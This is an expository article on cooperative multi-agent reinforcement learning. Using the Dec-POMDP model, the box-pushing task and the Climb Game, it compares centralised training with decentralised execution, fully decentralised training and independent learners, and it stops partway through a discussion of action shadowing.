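# Centralised training with decentralised execution, fully decentralised training and independent learners in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

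## What problem do cooperative learning agents face?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. When the agent takes an action, its environment changes and it receives a new observation. A single number, the reward, scores each step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and it learns by changing that policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

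In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning agents share an environment and a goal. The agents may be vehicles, mobile sensors or, more recently, language models that work on a problem together. Each agent acts on its own observations, but the outcome depends on what all of them do. The three main ways to train such teams are centralised training with decentralised execution, fully decentralised training and independent learning. All three face the same underlying problem, but they differ in the information that training may use.

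### Two robots and a box

In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2012) turned an old robotics exercise into a test problem. Two robots share a small grid with two small boxes and a large one. Either robot can push a small box alone, but the large box moves only if both push it in the same time step. The robots cannot communicate.

At each step a robot turns left, turns right, moves forward or stays. Its action works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It then observes what is directly in front of it: an empty field, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box. The team earns 100 for pushing the large box into the goal area and 10 for each small box. It loses 5 whenever a robot bumps into a wall or a box it cannot move, and 0.1 per robot at every step.

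A robot that observes the large box does not know whether its partner is beside it and ready to push. Even when both push together, both moves succeed only 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the goal is several cells away, each robot observes a large box in front of it whether or not the box has moved. The small boxes are also a safer option. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes a layout in which the robots start in opposite corners, each next to a small box, and have to travel to the middle to reach the large one.

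### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model for tasks like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, and "partially observable" means that the agents do not see that state directly. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists nine components, which in common notation form the tuple

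$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle .$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the box-pushing task |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the set of $n$ agents | two robots |
| $S$ | the set of states, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over starting states | arrangements of robots and boxes, 100 of them on the smallest grid |
| $A_i$ | the local actions of agent $i$; one action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ | four per robot, so 16 joint actions |
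| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ | covers the 0.1 chance that a robot fails to move |
| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | the shared reward for joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ | the gains and penalties above |
| $\Omega_i$ | the local observations of agent $i$ | five per robot |
| $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ | the probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$ | no chance involved: the state fixes what each robot observes |
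| $H$ | the horizon, or number of steps | for example, 10 |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards | 1, meaning no discount |

At time $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and every agent picks an action at the same moment. The team receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, the environment moves to a new state according to $T$, and each agent receives its own part of the joint observation. No agent observes the state itself, or what the others did or observed. (Some papers use "state" for joint observations or histories. Amato keeps the word for the true condition of the environment, which avoids a good deal of confusion.)

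Since one observation reveals little, an agent does better to remember. Its history $h_i$ is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and its local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. Policies that react to the latest observation alone are popular because there are fewer of them to search, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one local policy per agent:

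$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in I} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the joint history. The product form expresses decentralisation. One robot cannot follow the rule "push if the other robot is facing the box", because the other robot's history does not appear in its policy.

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Checking every joint policy is infeasible even for tiny tasks. Over three steps, a robot with five possible observations may have to act after 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 observation sequences. With four actions available each time, it has $4^{31}$ deterministic policies, and the pair of robots has $4^{62}$, or about $2 \times 10^{37}$. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, as does the worst-case difficulty of finding an optimal solution. If both robots could observe the state, the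 task would be far easier because an ordinary single-agent method could find the best joint action for each state, and each robot would carry out its own part.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning methods search for good policies using only experience, when $T$, $R$ and $O$ are unknown. Methods for teams build on a few single-agent ideas. In these, $h$ and $a$ are the history and action of one learner.

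**Return.** The return is the total reward from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that arrives two steps from now adds 81 to the return.

**Value function.** The action value is the return to expect on average after taking action $a$ at history $h$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid h_t = h,\ a_t = a \,\right].$$

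The history value $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$ over the actions the policy would choose. In a team, both quantities also depend on the partners' policies. Seuken and Zilberstein stress that one agent's policy therefore has no defined value without its partners' policies.

**Q-learning.** This method keeps an estimate $Q(h,a)$ for every history and action and corrects it after each step:

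$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \text{where } \delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h',b) - Q(h,a).$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the step, $b$ ranges over the actions available to the agent there, $\delta$ is the error in the old estimate and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If an agent values an action at 2 and the action ends the episode with a reward of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.8. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores another. A single agent that observes the state will learn the correct values this way, provided it explores enough and lowers its learning rate suitably. In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

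**Policy gradient.** A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_t \gamma^t\, Q^{\pi}(h_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and it is multiplied by the action's value. The simplest versions replace $Q^\pi$ with the return from a sampled episode, which is correct on average but varies a lot between episodes.

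**Actor-critic.** These methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate values while the policy, or actor, is learning. A simple update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \gamma^t \left[\, r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t) \,\right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. The bracket is positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted, and the action then becomes more likely. The critic learns from the same error.

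### The agent and the training algorithm

Amato separates the agent that acts from the algorithm that changes its policy, because the two can have different information. This is true even with a single agent. Its policy takes a history as input, never a reward, so only the algorithm needs rewards, and a trained robot can work where nothing measures them.

With a team the gap can be much wider. If both robots train in a simulator on one computer, the training program can read the position of every box and the observations and actions of both robots, although neither robot will have all of this information when it acts. If they learn in a real building with no link between them, the algorithm on each robot has only that robot's own history and the reward. A critic can use the extra information without breaking the rules of the Dec-POMDP because the critic can be discarded once the policies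 are ready, as Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The product formula for the joint policy restricts how the finished policies act, but not how they are trained.

Seuken and Zilberstein's solution of the box task is an extreme case, since it plans from complete tables of $T$, $R$ and $O$ instead of learning, and evaluates pairs of policies together. Each robot's policy still uses only that robot's own observations. In initial results on the smallest grid, the policies earned 97.91 over four steps, compared with −1.69 for random behaviour. The robots could coordinate without communicating because the algorithm had worked out both policies beforehand.

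### One reward or several

In a Dec-POMDP every agent receives the same reward. When one robot delivers a small box, the idle robot's algorithm also records the team's 10 points. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the usual meaning of "fully cooperative": $R^1 = R^2 = \dots = R^n = R$.

Some research instead gives each agent its own reward and asks the team to maximise the sum. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) argues that this set-up is more general, since a shared reward is the case where all individual rewards are equal, and gives the example of a soccer player who earns a reward for scoring. Adding up the individual rewards produces a shared reward with the same best joint policies, but loses the information about which agent earned what. Even the individual rewards don't establish which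 agent deserves the credit, because one player's pass affects another player's goal.

Whether agents have identical or individual rewards matters most when they train separately. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent observes the state and everyone's actions but only its own reward, while the goal is to maximise the average reward across all agents. For a team of fixed size, the average and the sum favour the same policies. An agent that learned only from its own reward would pursue the wrong goal, so the agents have to exchange information about values. If their rewards were identical, each agent could estimate the team's value from its own data.

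A shared reward need not be a sum of individual achievements at all. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, uses

$$R = S\left(1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{tokens the team generated}}{\text{tokens the team was allowed}}\right)\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.25,$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. (Tokens are the units of text that a language model produces.) A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875, whatever its size. A sum over agents would make larger teams worth more. An average would reward each agent for being right itself, which encourages the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus.

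### The Climb Game

The box task combines hidden information, chance, long sequences of actions and the need to coordinate. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the Climb Game, in which the need to coordinate is the only one of these difficulties. Two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, the team receives a payoff, and the round ends. Lyu and colleagues give the payoffs as follows.

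| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent 2 plays $u_1$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays $u_2$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays $u_3$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is $(u_1, u_1)$, which gives a payoff of 11, but aiming for it is risky because the team loses 30 if one agent plays $u_1$ and the other plays $u_2$. If an agent plays $u_3$, the team never gets less than 0, whatever its partner does. The joint action $(u_2, u_2)$ gives 7. Both it and $(u_1, u_1)$ are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can improve the payoff by changing its own action alone. To get from 7 to 11, both agents have to switch to $u_1$ at the same time.

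Anyone who could read the table would choose $u_1$ immediately, but the learners discover the payoffs only by playing, which is enough to make the game hard for agents that learn separately. The setup varies between papers. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) swaps the two agents, lists one agent's actions in reverse order and has the agents play 25 rounds per episode, so a perfect team scores 275 per episode.

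As a Dec-POMDP the game has a single state and a horizon of one step, and its observations carry no information. Histories drop out of the formulas, the return equals the reward, and the Q-learning update shrinks to the form that Claus and Boutilier use:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[\, r - Q(a) \,\right].$$

The action $a$ in this formula can be an agent's own action, which gives each agent three values to learn, or the joint action, which gives it nine.

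## What does each paradigm let the learner see?

Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners. In the Climb Game, an independent learner learns three values, one for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner learns nine, one for each pair of actions, so it has to know what its partner played. Both play the same game for the same reward and differ only in the information their learning algorithms can use.

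In most tasks, a training algorithm might use not only a partner's action but also the other agents' observations, the true state or the parameters of the other agents' networks. Each training paradigm specifies what information the algorithm may use while the policies are changing and what information the agents still have once the policies are finished.

### The permissions

In each table cell, the entry before the slash applies to training and the entry after it to execution. CTDE stands for centralised training with decentralised execution. Networked and strict decentralised training are both called "fully decentralised".

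| | Others' observations | Others' actions | Reward | True state | Others' parameters | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully centralised control** | yes / yes | yes / yes | shared / unused | sometimes / sometimes | one joint policy / one joint policy | with the controller / with the controller |
| **CTDE** | yes / no | yes / no | shared / unused | sometimes / no | yes / no | through the trainer / no |
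| **Networked training** | not needed / not needed | yes / not needed | own only / unused | yes / yes | neighbours' critics / no | with neighbours / not needed |
| **Strict decentralised training** | no / no | no / no | shared / unused | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| **Independent learners** | no / no | no / no | shared / unused | no / no | no / no | no / no |

The networked row describes Zhang and colleagues' method, in which every agent observes the state and so has no separate observations to pass on. Other networked methods may differ.

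"Yes" means that an algorithm may use the information, though many algorithms use only part of what they are allowed. "No" means that an agent gets nothing beyond its own observations, but these can still reveal a good deal about the other agents. A robot in the box task sees its partner whenever the partner is directly in front of it. Observations reveal much more in *MARLEM* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026), which presents software for simulating local energy markets, where households with solar panels and batteries trade electricity. The agents train separately and do not communicate, but their observations include indicators for the whole system, such as grid congestion. This is still strict decentralised training, even though each agent's observations summarise the effects of everyone's actions.

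The shared reward is also joint information, because it depends on what all the agents do. Even strict decentralised training needs something that measures the team's result and reports it to every agent.

### Fully centralised control

Under fully centralised control, one controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. A Dec-POMDP does not allow this, but it is a useful reference case because the best centralised policy earns at least as much reward as the best set of local policies, since a controller could always run the local policies itself.

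The controller turns the team into a single agent with a joint history and a joint action, so any single-agent method applies. In the box task, Q-learning would estimate $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ for each joint history and each of the 16 joint actions. This becomes harder as the team grows. Ten such robots would have about a million joint actions ($4^{10}$) and nearly ten million possible joint observations ($5^{10}$) at every step. The controller also needs fast and reliable communication with every agent for as long as the team operates.

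Some large systems still work this way. Amato gives the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II and controls all its units as one agent. Because the number of joint actions is huge, it chooses the parts of an action one after another.

### What counts as CTDE

CTDE gives the training algorithm the joint history, joint action, joint observation, shared reward and possibly the state, but this joint information is unavailable during execution.

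That describes common practice, but CTDE has no agreed definition. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had formally defined it, and he declined to do so himself. The September 2026 version of his longer textbook still includes the remark. He reads the term broadly, to include any centralised information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. This reading blurs the border with decentralised training. If agents agree on a set of random seeds beforehand but otherwise learn alone, Amato thinks either label would do.

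*Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training* (Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives a narrower account, in which a centralised algorithm learns something, such as a joint value function, that depends on more information than a single agent has, and the agents discard the shared information before they act alone. The survey's list of methods does not quite fit this account, because it includes RIAL, whose agents share network parameters during training and continue to send each other limited messages during execution.

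The CTDE algorithms in the same list share different kinds of information. MADDPG and COMA share joint observations and joint actions, VDN and QMIX share a joint action-value function, and MAVEN shares every agent's history along with the full state. A finding that CTDE outperformed decentralised training could therefore refer to the benefit of any of these.

Researchers also disagree about how agents should behave while they are still learning. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) requires the joint policy to split into separate local policies when the agents gather experience as well as when they execute. This rules out methods that train a centralised "teacher" policy and then train local "students" to imitate it, although Amato counts such methods as CTDE.

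It is also sometimes unclear what counts as decentralised execution. *ACPO* puts the agents in an order and lets each one calculate how likely the agents before it are to take each action. An agent can do this by keeping copies of their policies if every agent observes the state; otherwise it has to approximate. Matsunaga and colleagues consider this compatible with decentralised execution because the agents exchange nothing while they act, but each agent still stores other agents' parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is less strict, calling CTDE a design principle and allowing some communication during execution if the task permits it.

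Comparisons between paradigms work best when training is defined broadly and execution strictly. Methods may use different information during training, as long as each study reports it, but extra information during execution changes the problem that the team has to solve.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than reinforcement learning for teams. Amato traces it to the theory of team decisions, which Marschak, Radner and Ho developed between the 1950s and 1980. It is natural to work out a solution for the whole team and then give each member a part. Bernstein and colleagues brought the same division to the Dec-POMDP in 2002, with a central planner that computes the policies and agents that carry them out separately. Seuken and Zilberstein's planner for the box task belongs to this tradition.

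Planning of this kind needs a complete model of the task. Reinforcement learning removed that requirement, but the early methods also gave up the central view. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, observed that existing learners worked under the same restrictions in training as in execution. They argued that this was often unnecessary and made learning harder. Robots could train with help that they will not have during execution, much as actors rehearse with prompters and feedback that they will not have on stage.

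In the test problem, two small robots have to turn until they face each other. Each robot can turn, send an infrared signal, do nothing or declare that it is finished. A signal gets through only if the robots are already aligned, and if both send at once, neither receives anything. The team earns a large reward, $R_{\max}$, if both declare when aligned, and loses the same amount if either declares at any other time. Robots that explore at random will rarely find the right sequence.

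Kraemer and Banerjee split the problem into a learning phase and an execution phase because some information is easier to provide in a laboratory than in the field. In a laboratory, for example, a computer connected to an overhead camera can send two robots the directions they are facing, but in the field a third robot with a camera would have to follow them around. During learning, an outside observer gives each robot the true state and its partner's last action. The observer has no access to the partner's observations, so the joint information is incomplete even in this phase.

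The robots then have to learn to manage without the observer. Each one learns values $Q(s, h, a, a^-)$ that depend on the state $s$ and the partner's action $a^-$, as well as on its own history $h$ and action $a$. It also learns how well its history predicts the hidden information. Averaging over the possibilities gives values that it can use alone:

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a^-} P(s, a^- \mid h)\, Q(s, h, a, a^-).$$

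Suppose a robot's history makes it 90 per cent certain that it and its partner are aligned and that its partner is about to declare. If we ignore later rewards, declaring is worth $0.9R_{\max} - 0.1R_{\max} = 0.8R_{\max}$. The robot needs the observer in order to learn the individual terms, but after training it needs only their total.

Each robot runs its own copy of the algorithm, so only the observer is centralised. The journal version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2016), proved that the method converges in probability under certain conditions. In experiments, agents with the extra information learned faster than agents without it. Amato cites this version as an example of what CTDE came to mean in reinforcement learning, which is a separate training phase with some centralisation.

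### Two meanings of "fully decentralised"

Zhang and colleagues call their model fully decentralised because each agent receives its own reward and carries out its own action. No central controller collects the rewards or makes the decisions. Neighbours on a communication network exchange and average their critics' parameters, which gradually spreads information about everyone's rewards while the rewards and policies themselves remain private.

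These agents otherwise all observe the state and the joint action. If the box task worked like this, each robot would have a complete map of the grid and know what its partner had just done, lacking only its partner's reward. But a robot trained by CTDE has to act on what it observes directly in front of it.

Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same name for a much stricter set-up, in which agents may not share their actions, experiences or network parameters during training or execution. They put the 2018 method in a separate "networked" category, outside decentralised execution. Amato also prefers to call it "distributed" or "networked", because such methods assume that agents communicate.

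Amato describes this communication as happening during both training and execution, as do Jiang and colleagues. In the 2018 algorithms, however, the messages are used only to train the critics. Each policy takes the state as its input, so an agent that had stopped learning could act without messages. The distinction matters little when agents learn while they act, as the algorithms allow.

Even the strict sense, which bans agents from exchanging information, leaves open whether they can see the state. Jiang and colleagues write their methods for agents that observe the state, whereas Amato gives each agent only its own history.

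Turn-taking is another borderline case. In MA2QL, one agent updates its values while the others keep theirs fixed, and then another agent takes its turn. Jiang and colleagues include it among decentralised methods because the agents share no data. Amato separates such methods from ordinary decentralised training because someone has to coordinate the turns. He also points out that ordinary decentralised methods tacitly assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time. That takes some agreement in advance, even if the agents never exchange a message afterwards.

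### Where independent learners fit

The last two rows of the table are identical because an independent learner has access to exactly the same information as an agent in strict decentralised training. It is called independent because it uses that information to run an ordinary single-agent algorithm, without accounting for the fact that its partners are also learning.

Other strictly decentralised methods do make an allowance. Suppose that an agent in the Climb Game has learned to value $u_1$ at 11. It plays $u_1$ again, but its partner plays $u_2$ and the team loses 30. With a learning rate of 0.1, an independent Q-learner reduces its estimate to

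$$11 + 0.1\,(-30 - 11) = 6.9.$$

Distributed Q-learning, one of the methods Jiang and colleagues review, keeps the higher of the old estimate and the new result, so its estimate stays at 11. The agent has seen the same action and payoff as the independent learner, but its update rule allows for the possibility that the partner caused the bad result.

Independent learners are therefore only one kind of strictly decentralised agent. Jiang and colleagues organise their survey this way, with independent Q-learning and independent PPO (a policy-gradient method) as two of several entries. MALib's *MARL Training Paradigms*, the documentation of a software library, does not make this distinction. It lists independent learning, CTDE, fully centralised learning and networked learning, so the only obvious place for distributed Q-learning is under "independent".

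When independent learners fail, the cause could be a lack of information or a learning rule that makes poor use of the information available. Only a lack of information is an argument for centralised training.

### Labels that mislead

The Multi-Agent Transformer, or MAT, is often described as a CTDE method. Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, built it from the type of neural network used in language models. One part of the network, the encoder, reads all the agents' current observations. Another part, the decoder, then produces the actions one agent at a time. The policy of the agent in position $m$ has the form

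$$\pi(a_m \mid o_1, \dots, o_n,\; a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}),$$

so each action depends on everyone's observations and on the actions already chosen. This holds during execution as well as training, and for that reason Amato classes MAT as centralised execution.

The difference removes the problem that the Climb Game poses. If agent 2 knows what agent 1 has chosen, its best replies earn 11 after $u_1$, 7 after $u_2$ and 6 after $u_3$. Agent 1 can then safely play $u_1$, since agent 2 will never answer with $u_2$ by mistake. Similarly, the second robot in the box task could avoid pushing the large box alone.

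To compare their method, MAT, fairly with CTDE, Wen and colleagues added a version called MAT-Dec, which gives each agent a separate policy in place of the decoder. In a StarCraft battle with 25 marines on the team, MAT won 100 per cent of the time and MAT-Dec 86.9 per cent. In another, with ten marines against eleven, both won every time. The decoder supplies extra information and changes the network's design, so either could explain the gap in the larger battle. Even so, MAT-Dec is the right version to compare with other CTDE methods.

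"Centralised training" can also mean only that agents share a network and its training data. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searches for situations in which trained teams are likely to fail, using teams from two training regimes that it calls centralised and decentralised. In the centralised regime, all agents use one Q-network, which learns from everyone's experience. In the decentralised regime, each agent has its own Q-network. In both regimes, the networks never take two agents' observations or actions together as input.

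Sources disagree on whether sharing a network between agents makes training centralised. On Amato's broad reading it does, because a network that learns from every agent's data is a central component. Sharma and colleagues give an account under which such training is not centralised, since the network depends on only one agent's information at a time and the agents keep it for execution. Either way, the experiments of Gross and colleagues compare shared and separate networks, so they do not measure the value of a centralised critic. MALib adds to the confusion because its interface for independent agents can also train "a shared group of agents".

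A simple remedy is to report parameter sharing separately. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) classifies algorithms by the information available in training and in execution, and adds the suffix PS if the agents share parameters. Readers can then see how two methods differ in the information and parameter sharing they allow, without relying on the name of the paradigm.

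### When each paradigm is feasible

CTDE needs a training phase that is separate from the real task and gives access to joint information. A simulator usually provides this, but a laboratory can too if its conditions match those in the field. Kraemer and Banerjee could propose an overhead camera because turning to face another robot works the same way in any room. They suggested a simulator for a search through rubble, which would be harder to reproduce.

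If the agents have to learn in the field, the options depend on how they are connected. Without communication links, they can only use strict decentralised training, but links between neighbours make networked training possible even without a central computer. Zhang and colleagues had sensor networks, transport systems and power grids in mind, where a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. A controller that communicates with every agent can also become a bottleneck and a target for attack. But Zhang and colleagues' method requires every agent to observe the state and everyone's actions, a requirement that is hard to meet in a system spread across a city.

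Privacy can rule out central training even if the connections exist. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that CTDE depends on central infrastructure during training, which may be unworkable where privacy is critical. Salazar-Peña and colleagues argue that households in energy markets may not want to hand over detailed records of their electricity use, and that a central system creates a single point of failure. They conclude that even temporary centralisation contradicts the purpose of a decentralised market.

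This objection is strongest when training uses real people's data. A simulator with invented households exposes nobody's records, so CTDE there would be harmless, provided that the policies also work for real households. *MARLEM* is a simulator and could make all its data available to a central trainer, but it supports decentralised training so that researchers can study how agents would learn in an actual market.

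Jiang and colleagues argue that centralised components stop being effective when the number of agents varies. A critic built to take the observations and actions of five agents has no input for a sixth, whereas a strictly decentralised agent can carry on as before, although its partners' behaviour may change when another agent joins. The argument does not apply to every centralised network. MAT treats the team as a sequence of variable length, and Wen and colleagues trained it on some team sizes and then used it on others.

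Decentralised training can also make sense when joint information is available, as it may be in a simulator. The input to a centralised critic grows with every agent, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Amato notes that a large enough team can make centralised learning computationally impractical, and designers may then train the agents separately.

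## Why do independent learners treat other agents as part of the environment?

An independent learner keeps no record of what its partners did. Their choices still affect the outcome, so the learner can take the same action in the same situation and get a good result sometimes and a bad one at other times. The training algorithm treats this variation as randomness in the environment.

### The environment that one agent experiences

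Suppose first that every agent observes the state. Let $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the probability that the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and all the other agents together take $a_{-i}$. Agent $i$ controls only $a_i$. The others choose $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$, so the probability that agent $i$ experiences is an average over their choices. Jiang and colleagues write it as

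$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

The expected reward is an average of the same kind:

$$R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} R(s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

In the box task, suppose both robots are in position behind the large box. One robot pushes, and its partner pushes with probability $q$. Joint pushes succeed 81 per cent of the time, so the box moves with probability $0.81q$. If the partner learns to push nine times in ten instead of one time in ten, the probability that the box moves rises from about 8 per cent to about 73 per cent. The first robot's data would look the same if the partner had never changed and the box had become lighter.

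If the partners' policies are fixed, $P_i$ and $R_i$ are fixed too, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Q-learning will find the best response, which is the policy with the highest return when playing with these partners. The problem is still single-agent when agents observe only part of the state, but Amato counts the partners' histories as part of the environment's hidden state, because the partners act on them. For example, a partner that always waits two steps before pushing is like a machine with an internal timer that the agent cannot see.

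If the partners are learning, $\pi_{-i}$ changes during training and $P_i$ changes with it. Almost all single-agent methods assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, and this non-stationarity breaks that assumption.

### Independent Q-learning, step by step

In independent Q-learning, each agent runs its own copy of single-agent Q-learning. Amato's version for a Dec-POMDP works as follows for agent $i$.

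1. It creates a table with a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each of the agent's own histories and actions, for example with every entry at zero.
2. Each episode starts with an empty history.
3. The agent picks an action from its table, with occasional random exploration.
4. The other agents act at the same moment. The algorithm receives the shared reward $r$ and the agent's own observation $o_i$, both of which depend on the joint action.
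5. The algorithm adds $a_i$ and $o_i$ to the history, which gives $h_i'$.
6. It corrects $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ with the ordinary Q-learning update, using $r$ and the agent's own values at $h_i'$.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the episode ends.

Nothing in the procedure refers to another agent, but the partners' behaviour still enters the table through $r$ and $o_i$. Amato extends an earlier analysis by Lauer and Riedmiller to show what the table estimates:

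$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h}} \hat P(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h} \mid h_i,a_i)\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \hat P(o_i \mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b) \Big].$$

Here $\hat P(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h} \mid h_i,a_i)$ is how often the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and joint history $\mathbf{h}$ occurred in training when agent $i$ took $a_i$ at $h_i$. Each entry therefore averages over the actions the partners took, including their random exploration.

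The learning rate determines how far back this average reaches. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each update reduces the weight of everything before it by a tenth, so after 22 updates an entry's original value has a weight of just under 10 per cent. A smaller learning rate averages out random variation better, but it also preserves the effects of partners' old behaviour for longer.

### The Climb Game for one learner

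In the Climb Game, the long formula reduces to the average payoff of each action, weighted by how often the partner plays each of its own. Agent 2 chooses the row in the payoff table. If agent 1 plays at random, agent 2's three values are

$$Q(u_1) = \tfrac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.3, \qquad Q(u_2) = \tfrac{-30 + 7 + 6}{3} \approx -5.7, \qquad Q(u_3) = \tfrac{0 + 0 + 5}{3} \approx 1.7.$$

The action that belongs to the best joint policy has the lowest value of the three, and the agent drifts towards $u_3$. The same happens to agent 1, although the payoff table is not symmetric, so $u_3$ is worth about 3.7 to agent 1 and 1.7 to the other agent. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives both values.

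To see how much agent 1 would have to change, suppose it plays $u_1$ with probability $p$ and divides the rest evenly between $u_2$ and $u_3$. For agent 2,

$$Q(u_1) = 11p - 15(1-p), \qquad Q(u_3) = 2.5(1-p).$$

The first value is higher only if $p > 17.5/28.5$, or about 61 per cent, at which point $u_2$ has a much lower value. For agent 1 the threshold is 65 per cent. Each agent therefore has a reason to play $u_1$ only if the other already plays it most of the time, but under random exploration each plays it only 33 per cent of the time.

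The agents later leave $u_3$ too. Claus and Boutilier ran two learners for 2,500 rounds with Boltzmann exploration, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q(a)/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts high, so choices are almost random, and then falls until the agents nearly always take the action they value most. The pair first settled on $(u_3, u_3)$, for a payoff of 5. Agent 2 then moved to $u_2$, which raised the payoff to 6. Agent 1 followed, which raised it to 7, and the pair stayed at $(u_2, u_2)$.

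The payoffs explain why this took so long. If agent 1 divides its exploration evenly between $u_1$ and $u_2$, agent 2 gains by moving to $u_2$ only once agent 1 plays $u_3$ more than 92 per cent of the time. Below that, the occasional loss of 30 outweighs the extra point. Agent 1 needs agent 2 to play $u_2$ about 95 per cent of the time. Each agent has to wait for the other to explore less, and by then little exploration is left to discover anything better.

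### Three separate failures

Non-stationarity, action shadowing and the choice among equally good joint policies often occur together, but they have different causes.

**Action shadowing** happens when a good action looks bad because partners' current behaviour lowers its average value. It can happen even if that behaviour never changes. If agent 1 always played at random, agent 2 would face a stable environment, learn the three values above correctly and settle on $u_3$. That is the right response to a random partner, but it gives agent 1 no reason to try $u_1$. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which agents avoid the action because its value is low, and avoiding it keeps its value low.

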